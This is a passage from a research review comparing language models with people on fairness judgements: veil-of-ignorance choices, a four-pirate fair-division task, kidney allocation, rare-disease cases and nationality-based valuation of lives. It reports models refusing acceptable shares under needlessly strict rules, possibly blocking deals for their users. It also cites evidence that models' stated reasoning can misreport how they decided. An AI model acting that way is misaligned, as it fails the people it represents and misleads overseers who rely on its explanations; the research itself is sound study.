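The table shows why the choices are hard to interpret. Each figure is the certain income, in thousands of dollars, that a chooser would find as good as taking a chance in that society. The figures are calculated by applying the formula with ρ from the first section to incomes, assuming even odds. A lower ρ means more aversion to risk.

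| Society | High and low income | ρ = 1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 and 10 | **55.0** | 31.6 | 18.2 | 11.9 |
| B | 60 and 30 | 45.0 | **42.4** | 40.0 | 35.1 |
| C | 50 and 35 | 42.5 | 41.8 | **41.2** | 39.4 |
| D | 40 and 40 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | **40.0** |

Phi-4 consistently chose D, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 favoured B or C, and all four models avoided A. Dong and colleagues describe Phi-4 as egalitarian and Gemma 3 as utilitarian or tolerant of risk. But D has the highest minimum as well as the smallest gap, so Phi-4 could equally be following maximin or be extremely cautious. B and C fit a moderately cautious follower of Harsanyi. They also fit Frohlich and Oppenheimer's rule, which selects B with a floor of $30,000 and C with a floor of $35,000.

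In a second survey, each society had three versions, with a low, moderate or high chance of moving from the low-income group to the high-income one. The table shows each model's 100 choices, totaled over the three versions.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 33 | 7 | 30 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 | 6 | 32 | 46 | 16 |
| Phi-4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 | 16 | 14 | 26 | 44 |

Here DeepSeek-R1 seems more tolerant of risk than Gemma 3, since it chose the most unequal society in a third of its answers. Some of these choices are reasonable, because being poor in A matters less if you can soon become rich. Phi-4 always chose the high-mobility version of D, even though both groups in D have the same income, so moving between them changes nothing. The appealing label "high mobility" seems to have influenced its choice.

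A third survey removed part of the veil by telling the models where they would start and letting them migrate. Of 782 valid answers, 517 chose C and 43 chose D. But C was the only society with high mobility in that survey, so the shift away from equality may have little to do with the models knowing where they would start. Dong and colleagues have not yet compared the models with people.

### Testing the veil itself

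Neuman proposes a more systematic experiment but reports no results from it. The same model would answer the same questions about justice under several conditions:

- without any assigned identity
- with an identity, such as a rich person, a poor person, an employer or a worker
- behind a veil, without knowing which position it will occupy
- with an equal chance of being each person, or with chances that reflect the size of each group

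Neuman expects a model's answers to be interesting because people can't really forget who they are, whereas a model has no class, sex or nationality to forget. Its answers draw on the writings of many kinds of people, so it might come closer to impartiality than any one of them. But he notes that wealthy, literate and English-speaking groups produce much more of the text models learn from, and that later training may reward a cautious tone that merely sounds impartial. He would compare models before and after this later training to find out which stage is responsible for the answers.

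Comparing answers given behind a veil of ignorance with answers given when the model is assigned no identity would be a good check on the approach. If a model has no interests of its own, there is nothing for a veil to hide, so adding one should not change its answer. If the answer does change, the model may be reacting to a phrase it associates with Rawls. Neuman would also use invented groups, such as the Orins and Belans, so that familiar names don't prompt stock opinions, and would reverse the usual roles by making a historically dominant group the poorest.

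The probability of landing in each income group also matters in the four societies of Dong and colleagues. If exactly a third of the population is in the high-income group, average income is $40,000 in all four. If the share is smaller, D has the highest average as well as the highest minimum, so even a chooser who ignored risk would pick it. Phi-4's choice of D would then fit both utilitarian and egalitarian principles. To tell which principle Phi-4 follows, a researcher could state that half the population is rich and see whether it still chooses D, even though average income would be $15,000 higher in A.

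## Models judging whether their own share is fair

A recipient can only judge the share on offer. The 2024 models that acted as planners often left one person with far less than the others, but newer models are stricter than people when they judge their own share. *Ethical Decision-making with AI* (Khanna, 2026) presents both findings together. *Fair Like Us?*, by Han, Hosseini and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence that newer models are stricter.

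### Four pirates and ten items

The human answers came from an earlier experiment. For *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) paid 150 online workers a flat $1 each to imagine being one of four pirates who had found ten items of treasure. Each item was worth a random whole number of dollars, from 1 to 50, to each pirate. Every worker judged ten divisions. The researchers split the workers into five groups of 30, and each group got a different version of the task:

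| Version | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | own | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 2 | all four | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| 3 | all four | own | Keep your share or swap with another pirate? |
| 4 | all four | own, plus what each other pirate thinks their bundle and yours are worth | Is your share acceptable? |
| 5 | all four | as in version 4 | Keep your share or swap with another pirate? |

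Han and colleagues put the same questions, in the same order, to seven models: Phi-4 14B, Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model trained to imitate R1 (here called DeepSeek-70B), and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest. Each model completed all 150 questionnaires, giving 1,500 answers.

Both studies count "yes" and "keep" as judgements that the share is fair. This is questionable for "keep", because someone can think a share fair and still want a better one. "Yes" is also questionable, since several workers commented that a share could be acceptable to them without being fair to the whole crew. Hosseini and colleagues leave open whether the two questions measure the same thing.

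### Three weaker standards

One of the prompts for version 2 offers a pirate a jacket and a rum barrel. These are the four bundles, with that pirate's own values:

| Bundle | Items | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Own | rum barrel 46, jacket 12 | 58 |
| Pirate 1 | treasure map 15, stone bust 2 | 17 |
| Pirate 2 | silver brick 48, trophy 13, radio 12 | 73 |
| Pirate 3 | diamond 40, necklace 27, basketball 26 | 93 |

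The share fails both strict standards. A quarter of the total of 241 is 60.25, so 58 is not proportional, and the pirate would rather have the bundle of Pirate 2 or Pirate 3. But it passes three weaker tests:

- *Envy-free up to one good.* Without the diamond, Pirate 3's bundle is worth 53, and without the silver brick, Pirate 2's is worth 25. Both are below 58.
- *Proportional up to one good.* The share would reach a quarter if the pirate could add one item from somebody else's bundle. Adding the silver brick brings it to 106.
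- *Maximin share.* This is the most a person could be sure of if they split everything into n bundles themselves and then received the worst one:

maximin share of i = max over all splits into n bundles of (lowest vᵢ of any bundle)

Here the best split has bundles worth 66, 60, 58 and 57, so the pirate's maximin share is 57, and 58 is just enough.

A maximin share is a minimum for one person, calculated from that person's values alone, whereas the maximin principle compares people and picks the allocation in which the worst-off person gets the most. In the first section's example, Ruth can split the three goods into bundles worth 45 and 55 to her, so her maximin share is 45. Karl's is 40. Both (80, 40) and (45, 65) give each of them at least their maximin share, but a maximin planner accepts only (45, 65).

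Round-robin, in which people take turns picking goods, always produces an allocation that is envy-free up to one good. But with more than two people, it is sometimes impossible to give everyone their maximin share (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods*, 2022).

The researchers chose shares that would distinguish the standards. A share labelled "maximin share" or "proportional up to one good" was always worth less than a quarter of the total to its recipient, and one labelled "envy-free up to one good" always left the recipient envying someone. Version 1 also included very large shares, worth at least half the total, and small ones worth less than the maximin share.

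### Which shares people and models accepted

The table shows how often people and models said yes or kept their share, across all the versions in which each kind of share appeared.

| | Envy-free | Proportional | Envy-free up to one good | Proportional up to one good | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 66% | 39% | 48% | 46% |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 64% | 22% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 41% | 20% | 15% | 12% |
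| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 15% | 9% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 82% | 58% | 34% | 42% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94% | 53% | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 48% | 5% | under 1% | under 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 47% | 4% | under 1% | under 1% |

Five of the seven models accepted envy-free shares significantly more often than people did, and all but DeepSeek-70B accepted the three weaker kinds significantly less often. People and models ranked the standards in much the same order, but people's acceptance declined gradually, while the strongest models' acceptance fell almost to zero.

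These averages include the swap questions, where a low rate may only reflect a preference for more. Version 1 is a cleaner test because respondents judge whether a share is acceptable without seeing the other bundles. People accepted 85% of proportional shares and 78% of those that were proportional up to one good, a difference that was not significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every proportional share and almost none below a quarter, and Phi-4 did nearly the same. Gemma accepted only 12% of proportional shares.

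People's answers to version 1 fit a lower threshold, at about the maximin share. The exact cutoff is uncertain because the small shares and the ones that met the maximin share differed in value by an average of about 10% of the total, and people could have drawn the line anywhere in between.

### Agreement with individual people

Each model gave the same answers as the person with the same questionnaire 55% (DeepSeek-R1) to 67% (Phi-4) of the time. Larger models and better reasoners did no better, and GPT-5.6 Terra reached 61%. Models matched people most often on very large and very small shares, which people mostly judged alike.

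All of the models matched people less often than a simple rule would. In the human data, "yes" was the more common answer in versions 1, 2 and 4, and "swap" was more common in versions 3 and 5. Going by the rates that Hosseini and colleagues report, someone who ignored the numbers and always gave those answers would match people about 71% of the time, if any two swaps count as a match. The success of this rule may also help explain why fine-tuning on the human answers mostly taught Phi-4 to repeat the most common one.

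A model can reason well and still have low agreement with people, because people disagree with each other. The more consistently it applies one rule, the less it can match their mixed answers. People accepted 48% of the shares that were proportional up to one good, so a model that rejects all of these shares can match at most 52% of those answers.

DeepSeek-70B came closest to the human acceptance rates, but it did not share people's standards. It accepted very large shares less often than proportional ones, which someone who only wanted a big enough share would not do. In version 1, it accepted 82% of proportional shares and 70% of those worth half the treasure or more. When Han and colleagues changed the pirates to siblings who had won the items in a competition, it accepted 88% of the proportional shares and 40% of the very large ones.

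### Swapping bundles

In version 5, the recipient can see whether a swap would help or hurt the other pirate. Han and colleagues sorted the possible swaps into three kinds and calculated how often people and models made each kind when they had the chance.

| | Only the chooser gains | Neither loses | Only the other pirate gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 48% | 17% |
| Phi-4 14B | 99% | 85% | 0% |
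| Gemma 3 27B | 67% | 80% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 83% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 79% | 85% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 85% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 99% | 85% | 0% |

The models took far more of the mutually beneficial swaps than people did, under either definition of such a swap. People took 48% of the swaps in which neither side loses, and 19 of the 35 (54%) that make both sides better off, which is the definition Hosseini and colleagues use. People may have missed some of these swaps because the extra values made the task harder. Workers who saw these values rated the questions as more difficult on most comparisons.

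The evidence on generosity is weaker. The 17% figure for people comes from seven swaps in 41 chances. Some of the seven could have been mistakes, and any that were generous cost people no money, because their pay did not depend on their answers. When people couldn't see the others' values, they swapped for a bundle they valued less only 3% of the time.

Han and colleagues conclude that models are more self-interested than people, which holds for Phi-4, GPT-5.6 Terra and the two Gemini models. These took nearly every swap that benefited only themselves. Gemma and DeepSeek-70B did not differ significantly from people, and DeepSeek-R1 took such swaps half as often as people did. R1 apparently swapped mainly when doing so would not hurt the other pirate. People also held back somewhat when they could see the harm, making 72% of the selfish swaps in version 5, compared with 85% of the swaps that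 would benefit them in version 3, where they knew only their own values.

### How the question selects the criterion

Recipients can judge the same share fair or unfair depending on which question they are asked. The table compares versions 2 and 4 with versions 3 and 5, in which recipients saw the same kinds of share and the same information.

| | Said their share was acceptable | Kept their share |
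|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 31% |
| Phi-4 14B | 63% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 58% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30% | 26% |

People clearly distinguish an acceptable share from the best one available. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra barely make this distinction, as if a share were acceptable only when nobody else had a better one. DeepSeek-R1 showed the opposite pattern because it turned down so many swaps that would have hurt someone.

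Showing recipients the other bundles also affects their judgments. A third of the shares common to versions 1 and 2 were proportional, so a model that accepted only shares of at least a quarter would accept 33% of them. In version 1, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6 Terra accepted 33% and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 34%. When version 2 revealed the other bundles, their rates fell to between 14% and 19% because they also rejected many proportional shares. Phi-4 and Gemma accepted shares much more often in version 2, perhaps because it showed that some other pirate had less. People's acceptance rate changed little, from 80% in version 1 to 86% in version 2.

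The models also said yes less often when Han and colleagues asked whether the share was "fair" instead of "acceptable", and when the question was about the whole allocation instead of the recipient's share. The word "fair" had a smaller effect on the advanced reasoning models than on the others.

People also seem to switch criteria. Hosseini and colleagues trained statistical models to predict the workers' answers. For the acceptability questions, the best predictors were mostly about the worker's own share, such as its fraction of the total. For the swap questions, the best predictor was the largest gain the worker could get by swapping.

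### What the models wrote before answering

To find out which criterion the models used, Han and colleagues examined the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-70B and Phi-4. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read all 4,500 pieces of reasoning and labelled each with its main criterion. The results were:

- In version 1, the main criterion was proportionality in 75–100% of cases.
- In version 2, it was most often proportionality (28–47%), and in version 4 it was envy (56–95%).
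- In versions 3 and 5, it was the model's own payoff in 65–97% of cases, unless the share was envy-free.
- When the share was envy-free, the label was usually envy-freeness, whatever the question.

The difference between versions 2 and 4 may have arisen because the models used whichever test needed less arithmetic. The information about other pirates' values may have had little effect. In the example prompts, version 2 states what the whole treasure is worth to the recipient, but version 4 doesn't. To check proportionality in version 4, a model must therefore add up its values for the four bundles, whereas it can check for envy by comparing numbers already in the prompt.

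The exception for envy-free shares could come from the labelling. A model deciding whether to swap checks which of the four bundles it values most. If that is another bundle, the reasoning ends in a profitable swap and looks like concern for its own payoff, but if it is the model's own bundle, the same reasoning shows that its share is envy-free. The labelling model was also told which standard each share satisfied. When Han and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label everything a second time, they found that it sometimes just repeated the standard it had been given.

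The two labelling models agreed on 77.5% of the labels. They also agreed on the most common criterion in 68 of 75 combinations of model, version and type of share, and all seven exceptions concerned DeepSeek-70B. The three models shared the same main criterion in 21 of 25 combinations of version and type of share according to the first set of labels, but in only 15 according to the second. Han and colleagues read the disputed cases and agreed with the first set.

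Even a correct label describes only the model's written reasoning. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) cites evidence that models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 routinely write reasoning that doesn't reflect how they reached their answers. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reviews experiments in which a biased prompt changed a model's answer but not its stated reasons. DeepSeek-70B may be another example. Its reasoning in version 1 was mostly about proportionality, yet it accepted many shares worth less than a quarter, including 72% of those that were only proportional up to one good and 77% of those that only met the maximin share. R1's and Phi-4's answers do fit their reasoning, which is better evidence that they apply the proportionality rule than the reasoning alone.

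### Siblings, refugees and generous pirates

Han and colleagues repeated the experiment on five of the models (all but DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.6 Terra) with different characters and goods. The order of the standards stayed mostly the same, but some models' acceptance rates changed sharply. When refugees sharing disaster supplies replaced the pirates in version 1, Phi-4's acceptance of proportional shares fell from 100% to 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient, and its acceptance of shares that only met the maximin share rose from 7% to 43%. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed.

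Recipients in the refugee setting have reasons to answer differently, since refusing supplies or accepting too few could be dangerous after a disaster. Changing the setting from treasure to competition prizes gives them no such reason, but it raised Gemma's acceptance of proportional shares from 12% to 37%.

In another test, a single sentence in the prompt told the model that it was generous or selfish. The generous persona raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance of shares that only met the maximin share from 0% to 35% in version 1, and lowered its acceptance of very large shares from 100% to 37%. Both changes fit a generous person, who would accept less and object to taking half the treasure when three others share the rest. Han and colleagues describe such effects as selective because they don't all go in one direction. The selfish persona cut Phi-4's acceptance of proportional shares from 100%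 to 3%.

### Is a stricter rule safer?

Han and colleagues argue that a model should not insist on an exactly fair division. When goods are indivisible, such a division often doesn't exist, so a model that insists on one may turn down shares that the people it represents would have accepted. It could block a negotiated agreement that would have made everyone better off.

How often exact fairness is impossible depends on the number of people and goods. Manurangsi and Suksompong (2018) show in *When Do Envy-Free Allocations Exist?* that, if people's values are random, an envy-free division very probably exists when the goods divide evenly among the people and there are at least two each. When the number of goods is not close to a multiple of the number of people, an envy-free division can be unlikely even with considerably more goods per person. These results are for large groups, so they are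 of little use in a case with four pirates.

Exact fairness was always possible in this experiment, because Hosseini and colleagues built every kind of share, including envy-free and proportional ones, for each of their 20 sets of values. A model that rejected a share was therefore never rejecting the best possible one. The prompt also mentioned no consequence for refusing, so the answers don't show what a model would do if refusing left it worse off.

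Refusing could lose the pirate with 58 a lot. Suppose the pirate refuses, and the crew then either agrees on a new division that gives the pirate exactly a quarter (60.25) or fails to agree and leaves the pirate with nothing. Refusing gets the pirate more on average only if the chance of a new agreement is above 58/60.25, or about 96%. If the crew will keep talking until everyone is satisfied, refusing only takes more time. The argument is right about negotiations that can break down, but a model that accepted every passable first offer would also serve its user badly.

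Strict verdicts may not lead models to block deals. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of three players trade coloured chips that each player valued differently. The 216 human players earned real money. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, playing in separate groups, offered generous terms and accepted most offers, while people proposed trades that looked fairer but were refused more often. In the games with three kinds of chip, GPT-4o's groups achieved 62% of the possible gains, compared with 59% for the human groups. Both models are older than the ones that judged the pirates' shares, but Araujo and Uhlig's GPT-5 mini also accepted almost any positive offer in the ultimatum game, where a refusal left both players with nothing.

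People don't seem to mind a model that refuses on someone's behalf. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate moves in the dictator and ultimatum games were. Participants rated a refusal by a model no less appropriate than a refusal by a person, although they judged models' own dictator offers more harshly than people's. In the ultimatum game, a refusal usually punishes a lopsided offer. Someone could approve of that and still object to a model that turns down 58 because it is 2.25 short of a quarter share.

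## Models choosing between patients and other people who differ in need or merit

In most of the experiments so far, the prompt stated what each share was worth to each person. A transplant committee has no such numbers and knows only facts about the patients, such as that one is 32 and another is 55, one drank heavily, and one has two children. It must decide which of these facts count before it can compare the patients. Teachers awarding prizes and officials deciding who gets help face the same problem with effort and need.

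### Four principles for scarce treatment

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, list the main principles that bioethicists have proposed for scarce medical care: produce the most benefit, put the worst-off first, treat people equally, and favour those who are useful to others. Suppose there is one kidney and three patients:

| | Years of life gained | Condition | Other facts |
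|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, 30 | 25 | stable on dialysis | |
| Ben, 62 | 5 | will die within weeks without a transplant | |
| Cara, 45 | 15 | stable on dialysis | a nurse with two children |

Ana gets the kidney if the aim is the most benefit, and Cara gets it if the aim is social value. If the aim is to help the worst-off patient, the kidney goes to Ben if that means the sickest, or to Ana if it means the youngest. Equal treatment might mean a lottery, which would yield an average of 15 years, ten fewer than giving the kidney to Ana. None of these principles covers desert, such as whether a patient caused their own illness.

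The share of patients who are vulnerable can also affect the choice of principle. In a ventilator example in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion* (2026), treatment multiplies every patient's welfare by the same factor. If the factor is 1.5, a patient at 60 gains 30 and a more vulnerable patient at 20 gains 10. An "efficient" policy treats the better-off patients first, and a "fair" policy treats the vulnerable ones first. The paper derives a threshold for the vulnerable share, below which the fair policy is better and above which the efficient one is better. One reason to expect this switch is that when vulnerable patients outnumber ventilators, some of them go untreated under either policy, so even the fair policy can't raise the lowest outcome.

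### Fourteen choices between two patients

Dickerson and colleagues gave models 14 choices that other researchers had already put to people. In each, two patients need the only available kidney. The prompt gives each patient's age, number of drinks per day before diagnosis and number of dependents. The patients differ in one attribute in nine of the choices and in two or more in the other five. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model made all 14 choices in a single conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times.

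Models mostly agreed with people in favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. These choices are weak evidence of which principles the models applied, because each fits more than one. Favouring a younger patient fits maximising benefit, since that patient usually has more years to gain. It also fits one version of putting the worst-off first, since that patient has had fewer years so far. A lighter drinker may have a better prognosis or may just seem less to blame.

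The models differed in how they treated patients' dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, as someone would if they counted the benefit to the family. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models did the same when the patients differed in nothing else, but they departed from the human majority when the patients also differed in age or drinking. Gemini 1.5 Pro was inconsistent, and Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents.

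Claude's apparent preference depended partly on the order of the patients' descriptions. In all three choices that varied only the number of dependents, the patient with fewer was Patient A. When the researchers described Patient B first, Claude's preferred patient changed in 5 of the 14 choices, and all 5 involved a difference in dependents. In ten runs at a temperature of 0, Claude mostly chose the patient with more dependents in two of the three choices that varied only dependents. It may therefore have had no settled view about dependents and relied on the order of the descriptions instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept the same preferences in either order.

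The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17.3% of human answers went against the human majority on that choice. For the eight models with reported results, the share of answers that differed from the model's own most common answer ranged from 0.2% for Llama to 6.2% for Claude. Claude's share could be low, and its answers could still differ from people's about dependents, because each model was compared only with itself.

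As in earlier comparisons, we should expect some of this difference because the human answers come from many people and each model's answers come from one system. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that institutions would query one system repeatedly, so its answers would replace the whole range of human judgement.

### Which attribute comes first

A second experiment measured how people and models rank the attributes. It used eight patient profiles, which combined two ages (30 or 70), two drinking habits (one drink a month or five a day) and two states of health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problems). The 289 human subjects compared all 28 pairs of profiles, as did each model in 30 runs.

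People and models agreed on the best two and worst two profiles. In ranking the rest, people generally put age ahead of drinking, while many models did the opposite. Several models used a *lexicographic* ranking, in which any difference in the most important attribute outweighs all differences in the others. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the lighter drinker. People made more trade-offs, and sometimes chose an older patient over a younger one who drank heavily and had had cancer.

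These rankings partly depended on whether the model could see its earlier answers. When the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to always putting age first. Llama and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose whoever was labelled Patient A when a young heavy drinker competed with an old light drinker in the same state of health. When the questions shared one conversation, an early answer may have set a rule that the model followed for the rest of it.

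Dickerson and colleagues also tested models on choices that people are known to disagree about. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how many hours the patient would work afterwards. People gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Models often did not let child dependents or drinking outweigh a difference in the number of serious crimes a patient had committed. These models were not simply maximising health, since they weighed working hours, a measure of social value, as well as years gained, a measure of benefit.

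### When models can flip a coin

People often find such choices hard, and many will flip a coin if they can. When Dickerson and colleagues added a coin flip to the 14 choices, models hardly ever used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, but still much less than people did. Models also rarely chose alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". (Fine-tuning on human answers made some smaller models choose the coin flip more often, though frequently in the wrong cases.)

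By contrast, the models in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* usually took the option of deciding randomly between a patient with no history of unhealthy behaviour and one who had drunk heavily, taken drugs or smoked. The study tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 configurations.

| | Treat Patient A | 
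|---|---|
| People | 67.6% |
| Models without extended reasoning | 24.7% |
| Models with extended reasoning | 9.4% |

Most of the models' other answers were random allocation, with two exceptions. Llama 4 Scout chose Patient A almost every time, but the blameless patient was always A, so a habit of picking the first patient could produce the same result. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human pattern but gave the treatment to Patient B in about 20% of trials, compared with 3.2% for people.

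The difference between the two studies is probably due to the patients they described. In the second study, the patients were identical apart from the behaviour, and the prompt equalised its medical effects. Neither patient would benefit more or was worse off, so a planner who favoured the patient who would benefit most, or the one who was worst off, would have no reason to choose either, and a lottery is a natural way to break the tie. In the first study, most patients differed in something that could affect the benefit, such as age. Wording doesn't explain the difference, because models still randomised in the second study when the option was to "flip a coin".

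The models' behaviour in both studies therefore roughly fits a rule of choosing the patient who will benefit more, and choosing at random if both would benefit equally. The rule doesn't explain the weight some models gave to crimes or working hours. The models in the second study were mostly newer, and nobody seems to have tested them on the original 14 choices.

### Does it matter who is to blame?

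The models randomised even though they rated Patient B as highly responsible for the behaviour. Their average rating was 4.43 on a five-point scale, almost the same as people's (4.42). But they rated deciding on that basis as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7). They were also less likely than people to describe B as "at fault" for missing out on the kidney.

Extended reasoning led five of the seven models to attribute more responsibility to B, but did not make them more likely to act on it. When models rated B as highly responsible and still randomised, their written reasoning usually mentioned B's responsibility but gave fairness or equal treatment as the reason for disregarding it. This is the clearest evidence so far of models rejecting a principle that most people applied.

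Models without extended reasoning still gave some weight to blame when deciding who should get the kidney. They chose Patient A in 37.4% of trials when B had known the risks, but in only 12.6% when B had no easy way of finding out. People's answers changed little with B's knowledge. Models treated patients who had received false reassurance much like those who had no information, whether the bad advice came from a person or an AI.

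The researchers repeated the experiment with treatment for lung cancer and with hip replacements. Models chose the non-smoker in 12% of lung cancer trials, 16% of kidney trials and 23% of hip trials. The difference was not significant across models, and a few models accounted for most of it. Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning always randomised in the kidney and lung cases but chose the non-smoker in 85% of the hip cases, where smoking hadn't caused the disease but would complicate recovery from surgery. A planner who considered benefit but not blame would make the same distinction.

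Responsibility may matter more when models divide money than when they choose between patients. In Lukk's *FairFund-Bench*, described earlier, the cause of a person's need, such as a layoff or drinking, affected the models' decisions much more than the person's apparent race or gender. Models may be more willing to act on blame when the resource is money because a donor can give someone a smaller sum, whereas a patient either gets a kidney or doesn't.

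### Expensive treatment for rare diseases

In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of medical decisions. They used GPT-4.1 to draft short cases about patients with rare diseases, had people with medical or biomedical backgrounds review them, and kept 208. Each case ends with two defensible actions that favour different values: the patient's benefit, the patient's own choice, avoiding harm, or justice towards others who need the same resources. Eleven models had to reply with only "A" or "B". They were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-20B, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 14B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3.

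When justice was an option, every model chose it more often than any other value, from 57% of the time for Qwen3 14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-OSS-20B. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into four kinds (need, equity, equality and overall benefit) and found that equality was the most common of these choices. They conclude that models favour equal distribution over need.

That conclusion depends on the study's unusual definition of "equality", which concerns whether a very expensive therapy, costing perhaps $2 million a year, is justified when it uses up a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A utilitarian planner might well refuse such a therapy because the money could do more good for other patients. Refusing it is therefore weak evidence of a preference for equal shares. The final cases also set justice only against the patient's benefit or the patient's own choice, so the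 models apparently never had to choose between dividing resources equally and favoring a needier patient.

The models' choices also depended on who was making the decision. They tended to favour justice when a committee decided, and the patient's benefit or choice when a doctor or patient did. In the GPT models, the odds of favouring the patient's own choice were 5.7 times as high when an individual decided as when a committee did.

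But the researchers didn't change the decision-maker within a case. Committees appeared mostly in cases about shared resources, and only 6 of the GPT models' 357 answers to cases involving justice were for cases with an individual decision-maker. The models therefore usually had to weigh the patient's choice against justice, the most popular value, when a committee decided, and against something else when an individual did. They could have favored the patient's choice less often in committee cases even if they had ignored who was deciding. Giving each case to a committee, a doctor and a patient in turn would show whether the decision-maker matters. The researchers also didn't compare the models with humans, so it is unclear whether doctors or patients would have chosen differently.

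### Earnings from performance and from luck

Desert covers reward as well as blame. Economists study reward with the *impartial-spectator* experiment, in which an outsider can redistribute what two workers have earned. The spectator gains nothing either way, so the task is like a planner's, except that the workers have already earned what the spectator divides.

In the version by Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (*Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, 2026), online workers spent five minutes encoding text. The researchers paired them at random and gave $6 to one worker in each pair and nothing to the other. In some pairs the money went to the worker who had done more of the task, and in others a coin flip decided. The spectators, 271 MBA students at Cornell, could move any amount of the $6 to the loser in steps of 50 cents, knowing that one of their decisions might be carried out.

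The starting point is ($6, $0) in both conditions, so every formula in the first section gives the same answer for both. People's answers differed considerably. The table shows the inequality that spectators left in place, measured by a Gini coefficient equal to the gap divided by the total, with the equivalent split of the $6. (On this scale, a winner who keeps everything gives a coefficient of 1.)

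| | Winner chosen by luck | Winner chosen by performance |
|---|---|---|
| General US samples, pooled | 0.29 ($3.87, $2.13) | 0.57 ($4.71, $1.29) |
| MBA students | 0.43 ($4.29, $1.71) | 0.61 ($4.83, $1.17) |

MBA students accepted more inequality than other Americans, especially when it came from luck. They also responded more when redistribution wasted money. In a third condition, luck again determined the winner, but every dollar taken from the winner gave the loser only 50 cents. A spectator could reach equality only by leaving each person with $2, which destroyed $2 of the original $6. This loss raised the Gini coefficient of the students' allocations by 0.21, while studies of the general US population have usually found an effect close to zero.

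Researchers sort spectators into types by comparing what they do in the luck and performance conditions. Egalitarians equalise earnings in both conditions, libertarians in neither, and meritocrats only in the luck condition. *Fairness and Support for Redistribution* (Harrs and Sterba, 2025) classified each of 1,975 Americans individually from their decisions in both conditions. Preuss and colleagues estimated the share of each type among the MBA students as a group, so the two rows below are only roughly comparable.

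| | Egalitarian | Meritocrat | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 11.9% | 49.7% | 5.3% | 33.1% |
| MBA students | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

Many of the unclassified students were weak meritocrats, who took more from lucky winners than from productive ones but still left the lucky winners ahead. Harrs and Sterba also found that egalitarians supported real redistributive policies much more than libertarians did, so these small transfers reflect people's views outside the experiment.

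No published study appears to have run this experiment with language models as spectators. The kidney results suggest that models might treat past conduct as irrelevant and so equalise earnings in both conditions. But a model could consistently refuse to punish a smoker and still give a productive worker a bonus, and a life-saving organ is very different from $6. A version for models should put the luck and performance questions in separate conversations, since a model that saw both could easily guess that the experimenter expected different answers. It should also include the condition with wasteful transfers, because without waste every split has the same total.

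### Do models value lives differently by country?

Nationality, unlike need or merit, is hardly a plausible reason to save one person over another. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) reported that GPT-4o nevertheless valued lives in some countries far more than in others. The paper estimated that the model would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones.

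They never asked for an exchange rate directly. They gave the model many pairs of outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and made it choose one from each pair. From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, and then fitted a curve for each country X:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln(N) + b_X

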